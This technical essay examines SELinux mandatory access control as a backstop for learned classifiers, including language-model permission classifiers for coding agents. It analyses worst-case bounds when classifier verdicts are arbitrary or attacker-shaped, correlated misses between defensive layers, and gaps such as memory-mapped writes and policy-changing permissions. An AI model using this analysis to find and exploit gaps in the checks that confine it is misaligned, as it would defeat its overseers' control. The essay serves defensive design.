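# Mandatory access control as a backstop for learned classifiers

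## How SELinux and learned classifiers decide what to permit

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets the access rules centrally and the operating system enforces them, so the programs subject to the rules cannot change or waive them. SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux), which the US National Security Agency developed, implements this on Linux. According to GitHub's *Introduction to SELinux*, it is on by default in Red Hat and Fedora systems and in Android from version 5.0. A learned classifier is a model trained or prompted to judge whether to permit or deny a request. Classifiers can weigh circumstances that fixed rules cannot express, but they are sometimes wrong. Some engineers therefore combine the two, with the mandatory rules as a backstop that limits what a wrong decision can let through.

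A user called Joe starts a program, and the running program (a process) requests write access to `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux stores encrypted passwords. If the program is passwd, the standard tool for changing a password, the write is routine. If it is something Joe downloaded an hour ago, the write could give an attacker control of the machine. The user and the file are the same in both cases, so a sound decision has to depend on something else. SELinux uses a label attached to the process, while a classifier uses an estimate of how dangerous the write is.

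### Discretionary and mandatory control

Ordinary Linux relies on discretionary access control, in which each file's owner decides who else may read, write or run it. Anyone who can read a file can pass it on, even if the owner doesn't want them to. In an example from Stanford lecture slides, an owner restricts a private file to a group of friends, and one of them mails it to an outsider with a single command.

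The root account makes this problem worse because it overrides file permissions. Linux runs passwd as root no matter who starts it, because passwd has to rewrite `/etc/shadow`. *Concepts* (2006), a textbook chapter on SELinux, explains that a process running as root can reach practically any resource on the machine, so the administrator has to trust passwd with all of them, and that any other program running as root can also rewrite `/etc/shadow`.

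Under mandatory access control, owning a file or running as root does not exempt anyone from the policy. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) records that the participants settled on defining a mandatory policy as one "enforced by the system without user alterability". SELinux checks its policy in addition to the ordinary Linux file permissions, so a user can write to a file only if both allow it.

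### Labels and rules

SELinux attaches a label, called a security context, to every process and every object that a process might use. The label's three main parts are a user, a role and a type. In the textbook's example, the password file carries `system_u:object_r:shadow_t`, and a running copy of passwd carries `joe:user_r:passwd_t`. Most access decisions depend on the type, which SELinux users call the domain when the label belongs to a process.

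Rules connect domains to types. Cut down to three of its thirteen permissions, the rule that lets passwd do its job reads:

`allow passwd_t shadow_t : file { read write create };`

The word `allow` grants access. `passwd_t` is the domain of the process making the request, and `shadow_t` is the type of the object it is trying to use. `file` is the object's class, and a directory or socket of the same type would need a separate rule. The permissions in braces are reading, writing and creating.

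SELinux denies any action that no rule allows. Joe's command shell runs in the domain `user_t`, and no rule in the example lets `user_t` write to `shadow_t`, the password file's type. The shell therefore cannot change the password file, and neither can a downloaded program that runs in the same domain, even if it becomes root. This protection does not require anyone to have foreseen the program or listed it as harmful.

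A policy is in effect a long list of such permissions. Write $A$ for the set of all combinations $(d, t, c, p)$ of domain, type, class and permission that some rule allows. Leaving aside roles and the optional sensitivity levels, which can only narrow access further, SELinux permits a request exactly when its combination is in $A$. The permitted set of a domain $d$ is then

$$\mathrm{Permitted}(d) = \{(t, c, p) : (d, t, c, p) \in A\}$$

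These sets are finite and a tool can print them, but they are long. The default policy of Fedora 11 had 2,727 types (ImperialViolet, 2009), and a Fedora system has about 73,000 rules, according to the Stanford slides.

The rule form, known as type enforcement, goes back to a 1985 paper by W. E. Boebert and R. Y. Kain, which Katzke and Ruthberg reprint. Boebert and Kain were designing a secure computer, the Secure Ada Target, and wanted to guarantee that no page left the printer without its secrecy classification on it. Earlier integrity policies ranked programs and data by level and let information flow only downward. The program that added the classification had to turn raw data into something more trustworthy, which meant moving it up a level, so it needed a special exemption from the policy. Boebert and Kain replaced the ranks with a table that has a row for each domain and a column for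 each type:

| Domain | Unlabeled data | Labeled data |
|---|---|---|
| User programs | read, modify | no access |
| Labeler | read | read, modify |
| Printer output | no access | read |

Even a hostile user program cannot print raw data, because the output program cannot read raw data and only the labeler can produce labeled data. Anyone can confirm this from the table, since any access not listed there is blocked. The table does not show that the labeler prints the right classification, so Boebert and Kain needed a separate proof about the labeler's code.

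### How a process gets its domain

All of this depends on the right program running in the right domain. A new process normally keeps the domain of the process that started it, so whatever Joe launches from the shell would stay in `user_t`, passwd included. SELinux handles the exceptions through domain transitions, which take place when a process loads a new program. The move from `user_t` to `passwd_t` needs three permissions, and *Concepts* stresses that it fails if any one is missing:

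- `user_t` may execute the passwd program file, which has the type `passwd_exec_t`;
- `passwd_t` accepts files of that type as an entry point;
- `user_t` may make the transition to `passwd_t`.

Another statement, `type_transition`, makes the switch automatic, so Joe doesn't have to request it, but it grants no access by itself. The entry point separates the two versions of Joe's request. A downloaded program can be named passwd, but its file does not have the type `passwd_exec_t`, so it cannot enter the domain that may write to `/etc/shadow`.

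### From the kernel hook to the answer

The check happens in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every file operation on a program's behalf. According to the Android Open Source Project documentation, the kernel calls a hook function just before it performs a sensitive action, and the hook's result determines whether the action goes ahead. (Security engineers use the term reference monitor only for a mechanism that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify.) For Joe's write, SELinux reads the labels of the process and the file and looks for the pair in the access vector cache, a store of past decisions. If the cache has no entry, the security server, the part of SELinux that interprets the policy, makes the decision and the cache stores it.

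When SELinux denies a request, the program receives an error and SELinux writes a line to the audit log. In one example on GitHub, the system logger, running in `syslogd_t`, tried to append to a file called `messages`. SELinux denied the request because the file's type was `named_conf_t`, which marks the configuration of a name server, even though the file's name suggests an ordinary log.

A cached answer covers every later request with the same labels, class and permission, so it cannot depend on the details of one request. The Stanford slides give an example of a rule that does not fit: Andy may authorize expenses up to $999.99. Similarly, SELinux can let only `passwd_t` write to the password file, but it has no rule for "Joe may change only Joe's line". The passwd program has to enforce that itself, and if a bug makes it write the wrong line, SELinux will permit the write. A classifier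 can help draw such distinctions among the requests SELinux permits.

### Booleans, modes and unconfined domains

An SELinux policy can change while the system runs. An SELinux boolean is a named switch that turns a prepared group of rules on or off. *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System to Combat Ransomware's Capability* (Begovic, Al-Ali and Malluhi, 2026) connects such switches to a classifier. When the classifier detects suspicious encryption, a background program flips a boolean to withdraw write permission for protected types of file. Traditional Unix checks write permission only when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the file open can carry on writing. The design of SELinux's cache of access decisions therefore includes callbacks to revoke permissions that the kernel has already granted.

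Changing an SELinux boolean can change what the policy permits, so SELinux requires a permission, `setbool`, to do it. AlmaLinux's *access vectors* file lists `setbool` alongside `setenforce`, for switching enforcement on and off, and `load_policy`, for replacing the rules altogether. Android doesn't use booleans, and its policy never depends on the state of the device. The Android Open Source Project says this makes the policy easier to audit.

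In enforcing mode, SELinux blocks whatever the policy does not allow. In permissive mode, it logs the same violations but lets them happen, which helps an administrator who is still writing the rules but provides no protection. According to the Debian Handbook, permissive mode is the default on Debian until the administrator adds a startup setting.

Even enforcing mode leaves a large gap on many machines, because policies usually include unconfined domains, whose rules allow nearly everything. On Fedora, as GitHub shows, any user not mentioned in the configuration is mapped to the unconfined SELinux user. If Joe is one of them, the downloaded program probably runs unconfined too, and little besides ordinary Linux permissions protects the password file from it. Enforcing mode applies to the whole machine, but how much SELinux restricts a given program depends on that program's domain.

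### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A learned classifier decides requests with a trained model rather than by looking them up in a table. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, in which engineers train a model on access logs, past decisions or an existing set of access rules, and then use it to decide new requests. Some models, such as decision trees, yield rules that a person can read, but others, such as neural networks, do not.

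Many classifiers produce a score first and a verdict second. The ransomware system of Begovic and colleagues computes a risk

$$R(x, \mathrm{ctx}) = P_{\mathrm{enc}}(x) \cdot I(\mathrm{ctx})$$

where $x$ is the evidence about what the process has been doing, $P_{\mathrm{enc}}(x)$ is the estimated probability that it is encrypting data, and $I(\mathrm{ctx})$ is a weight for how much harm encryption would do in that context: which user, which application, which path, which type of file. The system permits the write if the combination is on a list of approved exceptions or if $R$ is below a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the estimate for Joe's program is 0.2 and the threshold 0.5. With a weight of 1 for a scratch file the risk is 0.2 and the write goes through. With a weight of 4 for the password file the risk is 0.8 and the same behavior earns a denial. SELinux gives one answer for one pair of labels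 until somebody changes the policy, whereas here the verdict can change from one moment to the next, as the evidence does.

Language models can fill the same role without outputting a score. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model judges the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project directory skip the classifier, while a write to `/etc/shadow` would reach it. The classifier runs in up to two stages, and the closing instruction in each serves as the threshold. The first stage answers yes or no under an instruction to err toward blocking. The second reconsiders whatever the first flagged, with the same input but a different closing instruction.

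A classifier can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false permit lets through a request it should have denied, and a false deny blocks one it should have permitted. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. On 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic's first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. On a separate set of 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted, it let 6.6% through. Adding the second stage cut false denies to 0.4% and raised false permits to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 cases, but the increase is expected. At the extreme, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) includes a baseline that executes every request, so it has no false denies and a false permit rate of 100%.

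Measuring either rate requires knowing the right answer. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) collected 14,682 decisions by people on apps' requests for access. People refused 8% of the requests that a task plainly needed. For discretionary tasks, the refusal rate ranged from 16% to 86% by task, so for many requests a "wrong" decision is one that goes against a particular user's wishes.

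"False permit" and "false deny" are clearer names for the two errors than the more common "false positive" and "false negative", because studies differ on which outcome is the positive one. In the survey by Nobi and colleagues, a positive is a grant, so a false positive is an access that the model wrongly authorized. In Anthropic's engineering post, a positive is a block, so a false positive is a harmless action that the classifier stopped. A low false positive rate therefore indicates safety in the survey but convenience in the post.

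Error rates describe how a classifier performed on tested requests. They put no limit on its next verdict, especially when an attacker can shape the request. Suppose the verdict on Joe's downloaded program is arbitrary, either random or whatever the attacker wants. If SELinux also enforces a policy on the program, what remains true about the password file?

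## Ways to combine a classifier with a policy

Ways to combine a classifier with a policy differ in what the classifier's verdict controls. The classifier might block requests that the policy permits, approve requests that the policy denies, choose between policies, attach the labels that the rules refer to, or write the rules themselves. These five arrangements protect the system's password file to very different degrees when the verdicts are arbitrary.

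A program could make any request in a set $R$. The policy permits a subset $P$, and the classifier permits a subset $C$. If the classifier is arbitrary, $C$ could be any subset of $R$, including the one an attacker would choose. The worst case for a way of combining the two is the largest set of requests that could run, across all choices of $C$.

Suppose Joe's downloaded program is a photo organizer, and the administrator has given it a domain of its own, `photo_t`. It makes ten requests:

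| Request | What the program asks to do | Right answer | In $P$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `library` | read a shared system library | permit | yes |
| `view` | read one of Joe's photos | permit | yes |
| `rotate` | save a rotated version of a photo | permit | yes |
| `scramble` | overwrite a photo with encrypted data | deny | yes |
| `import` | read a photo from a USB stick | permit | no |
| `map` | fetch a map from the internet | permit | no |
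| `upload` | send Joe's photos to an unknown server | deny | no |
| `mail` | read Joe's saved mail | deny | no |
| `key` | read Joe's private login key | deny | no |
| `shadow` | write to `/etc/shadow` | deny | no |

This policy also has faults. It permits `scramble` along with `rotate` because both write to a file of the photo type, and SELinux cannot distinguish between them. It denies `import` and `map`, which Joe would want, because the administrator wrote no rules for USB sticks or the network.

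At the extremes, a broken classifier permits everything or denies everything. If the classifier picks a policy or a label instead of answering yes or no, this means that it always picks one that lets the request through, or always picks one that blocks it, whenever such a choice is available.

### Veto

In a veto arrangement, a request runs only if the policy and the classifier both permit it:

$$P \cap C \subseteq P$$

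The classifier can remove requests from $P$ but never add any, so the bound is $P$ whatever $C$ is. With the classifier that permits everything, `library`, `view`, `rotate` and `scramble` run, and the write to `/etc/shadow` fails just as it would with no classifier. With the classifier that denies everything, nothing runs, and the photo organizer probably can't even start because it can't load its libraries.

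Linux already combines its ordinary file permissions with SELinux in this way. The kernel makes its own checks first and calls SELinux only if they pass. *Linux Security Modules* (2002) describes the interface that Wright, Cowan and colleagues designed for modules such as SELinux. They chose this order mostly for simplicity, since letting a module overturn the kernel's refusals would have needed many more hooks. They made a limited exception for capabilities, the privileges that let a process override ordinary file permissions.

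A veto works equally well on language-model agents, in which a model chooses which software tools to call. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models and found unauthorized call rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when nothing filtered the tools. The strongest prompt still left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked. A proxy outside the model hid unauthorized tools and checked each call, which reduced the rate to 0%. This result follows from the formula because the model's choices correspond to $C$, and no choice of $C$ can add a tool to $P$.

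### Exceptions

A veto can't give Joe `import` or `map`, because the policy denies both. Some designers therefore let the classifier approve requests outside $P$, provided that they belong to an eligible set $X$. What runs is then

$$P \cup (X \cap C) \subseteq P \cup X$$

Suppose the administrator makes USB sticks and network connections eligible. Then $X$ contains `import` and `map`, but also `upload`, because `upload` opens a connection too. The classifier that permits everything now lets seven requests run, including `upload`. The four requests in $P$ still run with the classifier that denies everything, because they never reach the classifier.

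Some coding agents use a classifier to review actions that go beyond a fixed limit. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a model approves or denies only requests to exceed the limits that the operating system sets on the Codex agent. Claude Code's auto mode sends writes outside the project directory to its classifier.

If $X$ is everything, the bound is $R$ and the policy limits nothing. This can happen by accident if the classifier is allowed to approve loading a new policy or switching SELinux to permissive mode, because one wrong approval then removes $P$ for every later request.

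Exceptions granted by people carry a similar danger. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, warned that an organization that makes too many ad hoc exceptions to its policy could face unbounded risk. They proposed a scale of estimated risk with two boundaries. The system allows any access below the soft boundary and denies any above the hard one. In between, it allows access with precautions such as extra auditing, and it can charge the risk to the user's budget. The budget can limit how often a program repeats a permitted request, which the set of permitted requests $P \cup X$ does not do.

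However, the hard boundary is only as reliable as the risk estimates. Cheng and colleagues planned to calculate these estimates with a formula. If a learned classifier supplied them instead, it could score any request as low risk, and $X$ would again be everything. To keep the bound, engineers have to define $X$ by something the classifier doesn't compute, such as a file's type or path.

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) do this for agents. Their approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and a mandate registered in advance lists what it may approve. They proved that an attacker who controls everything in the model's prompt cannot push through a call that fails a release requirement, unless the mandate covers that requirement. Each approval applies to one exact call and does not carry over to later ones. The approver can still be wrong about anything inside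 its mandate, so the bound is $P \cup X$, not $P$.

### Switching

Here the administrator prepares several policies, $P_1$ to $P_n$, and the classifier chooses which one is in force. Over time, the program can do anything that at least one of them permits:

$$P_1 \cup P_2 \cup \dots \cup P_n$$

Suppose Joe's administrator doesn't want any program that can change photos to have internet access. One policy, for editing, permits `library`, `view`, `rotate` and `scramble`. The other, for going online, permits `library`, `view`, `map` and `upload`. The classifier that permits everything picks whichever policy allows the next request, so all six requests in the union run. Neither policy allows both `scramble` and `upload`, but a classifier that switches between them allows both within seconds. Switching can therefore defeat a design whose safety depends on keeping two permissions apart. With the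 classifier that denies everything, only `library` and `view` run, because both policies permit them.

SELinux has built-in booleans for switching between policies, and $b$ of them can produce up to $2^b$ policies. Debian's *booleans* manual page gives the example of `httpd_enable_cgi`, which lets a web server run scripts. If a classifier controls that boolean, the bound includes running scripts, even if the administrator leaves the boolean off by default. In the ransomware prototype of Begovic and colleagues, two booleans control write and append access to labeled files, so the worst case is the policy in which neither boolean blocks access.

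### Labeling

A classifier can also leave the rules alone and decide which type each file gets. Let $L(o)$ be the set of types that it may assign to an object $o$. Using the set $A$ of allowed combinations from the previous section, the worst case for a program in domain $d$ is

$$\{(o, c, p) : (d, t, c, p) \in A \text{ for some } t \in L(o)\}$$

In words, a request might run if the rules would allow it under any type the classifier could choose.

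Suppose the classifier sorts the files in Joe's home directory into photos and private files, and `photo_t` may read and write photos but has no access to private files. Correct labels reproduce $P$. The classifier that permits everything labels every file a photo, which adds `mail` and `key` for a total of six. It cannot add `shadow`, because it doesn't label anything outside the home directory. The classifier that denies everything labels every file private, and only `library` runs. The rules are the same in all three cases, so an auditor who read only the rules would find nothing wrong.

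Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, measured how much damage ordinary labeling mistakes do. They built a gate that decides which of 24 people and roles may receive each of 105 synthetic documents, most of them clinical records, which makes 2,520 decisions. With human-written labels, the gate matched the intended policy every time. They then had six language models write the labels, in seven configurations, and left the gate unchanged. Depending on the configuration, the gate wrongly allowed 9 to 64 releases and wrongly refused 26 to 100. The configuration with the fewest wrongful releases also had the most wrongful refusals. Because the policy permits only 259 of the 2,520 possible releases, those 100 refusals blocked 39% of legitimate access.

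The models matched the intended sensitivity level on 78% to 86% of documents. They were much worse at listing which roles may read a document, and Thornton and colleagues traced every wrong decision to that list. A reader can tell from a medical record that its contents are medical, but not whom the clinic trusts with it. These errors occurred without an attacker, and the worst case would release far more. The one public document was open to all 24 people, so a labeler that marked every document the same way as that one would have released all 2,520.

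A policy can limit what a wrong label allows by capping how permissive labels can be. In Kravchenko and colleagues' design, each component that resolves unknown labels has such a cap, and the check fails if no component can resolve the label. But a missing label can also cause a leak. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds an action back if it fails to recognize a value as trusted, but releases data if it fails to recognize the data as sensitive.

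### Writing rules

The last arrangement gives the model the most power, because the model writes the rules that determine which requests run. These rules permit a set $W$, which could be all of $R$. The model could therefore block all ten requests or allow all of them, including the write to `/etc/shadow`.

A model can write rules that are too broad by mistake. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) lists errors that syntax checks and compilers don't catch. A model asked to give access to "the assigned nurse" may give it to every nurse, or it may drop a condition such as "for their team". Systems that learn rules from records of past behavior, as *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) does for agents, need an outer limit for the same reason.

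If a fixed outer policy permits only the set $O$, then only $W \cap O$ runs, which never exceeds $O$. In the example, an outer policy that excludes only `key` and `shadow` limits the damage to eight requests.

SELinux has two mechanisms that can serve as this limit. A `neverallow` rule names permissions that no other rule may grant. According to *SELint* (2016), Google uses these rules to stop phone makers from weakening Android's core protections, although the normal build checks them only when it compiles the policy. A `typebounds` statement ties one domain to a parent, and Android's *cil type statements* explains that the child cannot have more permissions than the parent. *Policy Specialization* proposes using this to let applications define their own SELinux domains while remaining confined.

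*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the owner of a data source sets the maximum access an agent can have. A separate policy for each agent can only narrow that access, and no later approval can reverse the owner's denial.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly, then checks whether the revised policy permits any call that the old one did not. If it does, someone or something has to approve the change; otherwise, the change takes effect automatically. Only 6% of revisions on the AgentDojo benchmark needed approval.

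This guarantees that the permitted set cannot grow without approval, but how much protection that gives depends on the approver. If the system refuses every expansion, the bound is the initial policy, which a model also wrote, and if it approves every expansion, there is no bound. With every expansion approved, attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded only 1.0% of the time, down from 39.9% with no defense. That result shows that the model wrote good rules against those attacks, but it doesn't put a limit on what bad rules would permit.

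Shi and colleagues also let an organization add a fixed policy, and they state that the combined rules never permit a call that the fixed policy wouldn't. Their published algorithm doesn't fully guarantee this. If the fixed policy has no rule for a call, the algorithm uses the model-written rules, which may permit the call even though the fixed policy alone would have blocked it by default. Only calls that the fixed policy explicitly forbids are certain to stay blocked. In Joe's case, if the fixed policy forbade `key` but didn't mention `shadow`, access to the password file would depend on the model-written rules.

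### False permits and false denies

The two broken classifiers produce these results:

| Arrangement | Worst-case bound | Classifier permits everything | Classifier denies everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | $P$ | 4 run, 1 harmful | 0 run, 5 useful blocked |
| Exceptions | $P \cup X$ | 7 run, 2 harmful | 4 run, 2 useful blocked |
| Switching | union of the $P_i$ | 6 run, 2 harmful | 2 run, 3 useful blocked |
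| Labeling | anything allowed under an assignable type | 6 run, 3 harmful | 1 runs, 4 useful blocked |
| Writing rules | $R$ | 10 run, 5 harmful | 0 run, 5 useful blocked |
| Writing rules within $O$ | $O$ | 8 run, 3 harmful | 0 run, 5 useful blocked |

Let $G$ be the requests that ought to run. Under a veto, the only harmful requests that can get through are those in $P \setminus G$, which here contains only `scramble`, but every useful request in $G$ could fail. SELinux can refuse a request that the classifier wrongly approved, but it cannot carry out one that the classifier has stopped. Adding more checks with a veto doesn't help useful requests get through, because each check can only block more requests.

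Millstone and colleagues tested enforcement in 3,621 trials. In their main comparison, it cut the rate at which agents exposed protected data or completed a forbidden action from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Agents may have been fulfilling some of those lost requests unsafely, since the share of tasks that were both useful and safe rose.

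Some requests in the table are allowed even when the classifier denies everything, but only because its decisions don't apply to them. An administrator can protect `view` from false denies by never sending it to the classifier, but the classifier can't catch misuse of requests it doesn't receive. Under exceptions, `scramble` runs even when the classifier would deny it.

### Why the error rates don't multiply

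*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of successive checks, assuming that they fail independently. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$, the attack gets past all the layers with probability $\prod_i m_i$. Under that assumption, a policy and a classifier that each miss 20% of harmful requests would together miss 4%.

The photo organizer shows how this can go wrong. Its policy misses one of the five harmful requests, `scramble`. Suppose the classifier also misses `scramble` and catches the other four. Each has a miss rate of 20%, and so does the pair, which is five times what multiplication predicts. Such an overlap is quite plausible, because a program that encrypts a photo and a program that edits one both read the file and write it back. The correct formula is

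$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \Pr(\text{policy misses}) \times \Pr(\text{classifier misses} \mid \text{policy misses})$$

The last factor is the classifier's miss rate on the cases that the policy misses. It could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the classifier's overall miss rate doesn't determine it.

Two layers can miss the same cases even if separate teams built them. Suppose two classifiers catch every attack in an easy half and each misses 40% of the hard half, independently of the other. Both miss 16% of the hard half, which is 8% of all attacks. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 20% would give only 4%. Eckhardt and Lee showed that varying difficulty is enough to make independently developed programs fail together, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude that different versions of a program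 cannot be assumed to fail independently.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* also describes an earlier test of seven defenses against jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model break its rules. In all fifteen pairs of defenses that the researchers could compare, the two defenses tended to miss the same attacks. The correlation between their misses ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the two always miss together. Almost all of this correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

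A hand-written SELinux policy and a classifier may share fewer weaknesses than those seven defenses did, because they work so differently. There is less reason to expect this if a language model also wrote the policy or its labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the layers protecting an agent fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

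Multiplying the two miss rates can give the wrong miss rate for the pair when an attacker knows the policy. If SELinux always denies `mail` and `shadow`, the attacker sends only `scramble`. The policy misses all of those requests, so the pair misses as many of them as the classifier does. Anyone testing a classifier for use with a policy should therefore measure its miss rate separately on harmful requests that the policy permits.

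## What the policy guarantees, and on what conditions

Each of the five ways to combine a classifier with a policy has a bound $B$, the largest set of requests that could run if the classifier's verdicts were arbitrary. For a veto, $B$ is the permitted set $P$, and for exceptions it is $P \cup X$. Write $E(c, x)$ for the requests that the system carries out when the classifier is $c$ and the input is $x$, where the input covers everything that the program, its user and any attacker send. The guarantee is

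$$E(c, x) \subseteq B \quad \text{for every classifier } c \text{ and every input } x$$

$B$ is the same for every $c$ and $x$, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how often it is wrong. It would hold even if an attacker had trained the classifier. Under a veto, Joe's photo organizer can't write to `/etc/shadow`, however many times it tries.

A classifier on its own gives a weaker kind of protection. If it misses each harmful request with probability $m$, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in $n$ attempts is

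$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

If a classifier misses 1% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.01%. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Resending a request that the classifier always refuses gains an attacker nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

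The guarantee also has conditions, and it can fail completely if one of them doesn't hold. Someone who knows of a suitable flaw in the kernel might get past SELinux every time, not 1% of the time. The policy still differs from a defense that probably works, because repeating a denied request doesn't make it more likely to be allowed. Engineers can also check the policy's conditions, and often fix any that don't hold, before anyone attacks, whereas they can't learn what to fix from a miss rate.

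### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. SELinux is roughly such a monitor. It returns an error instead of ending the program, but Schneider argued that allowing this response too would not change which policies are enforceable.

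Such a monitor knows only what the program has done so far. It has to judge each run without knowing how other runs would have gone. It also can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will make up for it, because the program might stop before then. And it can only act on a violation that shows up after a finite number of steps. The policies that meet these requirements are called safety properties, and they have the form "this never happens". Formally, $\Gamma$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

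$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

Here $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, every forbidden run has an opening stretch that no continuation can make acceptable.

Access control fits this definition because a run breaks the policy at the moment the program attempts a forbidden operation. Schneider's example, "send no messages after reading a file", also fits, but an SELinux `allow` rule can't express it directly because the rule grants access based on labels, not on what the process did earlier.

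"The photo organizer eventually saves Joe's photo" is not a safety property, because a monitor can't detect a violation at any step. However long the program has gone without saving, it might still save. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. Adding a deadline turns such a promise into a safety property, but if the deadline is in seconds, the monitor still can't enforce it because it can't stop the clock. A monitor that could act on the program's behalf could enforce more than SELinux, which can only refuse the program's requests.

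Schneider also showed that ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property. So if SELinux already enforces $P$, $P$ still holds after adding any classifier that only blocks additional requests. Even a useless monitor that stops everything satisfies every safety property.

### Anderson's reference monitor

Schneider assumed that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't interfere with it. Both assumptions appear in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who would write their own programs. Anderson's panel recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which compares every reference to a program, file or device with a list of authorized references. It set the three requirements that still define the term: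 the mechanism must resist tampering, check every access and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

Programs that run with the checks suspended become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the requirements too. Anderson applied this to GCOS III, an operating system for a large Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system was therefore part of the mechanism, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

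Linux has the same problem on a much larger scale. SELinux runs inside the kernel, and a serious flaw elsewhere in the kernel can undermine it, so engineers would have to verify the whole kernel, which is tens of millions of lines long. SELinux therefore falls short of the third requirement, and engineers can test but not prove that it is tamper-proof and always invoked.

Anderson's requirements cover the mechanism, but not whether the list of authorized references is correct. For SELinux, the labels must also be right, and the rules must express what the administrator meant.

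### The kernel checks every access

A check provides little protection if the rules allow nearly everything, as they do for an unconfined domain. The guarantee still holds, but $B$ is almost the whole of $R$. In *Security Enhanced (SE) Android*, Smalley and Craig (2013) describe bringing SELinux to Android at the National Security Agency. They counted 61 unconfined domains in Fedora's policy and 3 in their own, and none of the 3 was for apps. They could keep the number low because they wrote a small policy for one system, with 1,251 `allow` rules compared with Fedora's 96,010. On a general-purpose machine, an administrator can still confine the program that a classifier judges, as Joe's administrator did with `photo_t`.

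Some accesses don't pass through the kernel. A program can ask the kernel to map a file into its memory. The kernel can check that request, but afterwards the program reads and writes the file with ordinary memory instructions. Schneider describes the general case, in which a monitor that relies on hardware traps (the events that hand control to the kernel) doesn't detect a memory access that causes no trap.

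This does little harm under a fixed policy, because the rules that allowed the mapping are still in force, but it matters when a classifier switches the rules. Suppose the photo organizer maps a photo at 11:59, and at noon the classifier flips a boolean to withdraw write access. The program may be able to keep writing to the mapped photo until the kernel removes the mapping or the program ends. If the program had only opened the photo, each later write would be a new call to the kernel, which could check it again. The bound for switching still holds, because it is the union of the policies and one of them permitted the mapping. But the administrator can't assume that the photo is safe from noon onward unless the system also removes the mapping or ends every process that has the file mapped.

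Services can also carry out requests that the kernel doesn't detect. Android apps share much of their data through system services, and the kernel detects only that an app is communicating with the process that hosts them. Smalley and Craig added SELinux checks to two important programs: the one that sets system properties and the one that starts apps. They gave up on adding checks to the other services, partly because one request can pass through several of them, and each would need to track the original caller. Instead they built a separate mandatory layer that checks an app's permissions when the user installs it. That layer can't stop an installed app from misusing the permissions it has.

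The kernel can, however, control which processes may communicate. If `photo_t` can't contact the mail service, it can't request Joe's mail from it. For the services that a program does need, the guarantee depends on their own checks, so those services are part of the security mechanism in Anderson's sense. SELinux also can't protect against some hardware if an attacker controls it, such as a phone's radio processor with direct access to memory.

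Finally, the kernel may skip a check by mistake. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-004 Process Exit Race Condition* (2026) describes such a flaw, which could let an attacker obtain files that a privileged process had open, including the encrypted passwords in `/etc/shadow`. Rules about who may open the password file don't prevent this, because the attacker gets the file from a process that was allowed to open it.

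### Nobody can alter the monitor

A program that takes control of the kernel can ignore SELinux or switch it off. Smalley and Craig acknowledge that SELinux can't stop programs from exploiting most kernel flaws. It can stop some exploits, because a program has to reach the flawed code first. If a policy denies a program access to a part of the kernel it doesn't need, the program can't exploit any flaws there, including ones nobody has found yet. This helps least with the parts that every program needs.

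Because $B$ lasts only until somebody replaces the rules, an attacker with a permitted way to change the policy doesn't need a kernel flaw. An administrator can search the policy for every domain that may load rules, flip booleans or turn off enforcement, and make sure that no program the classifier supervises runs in any of them.

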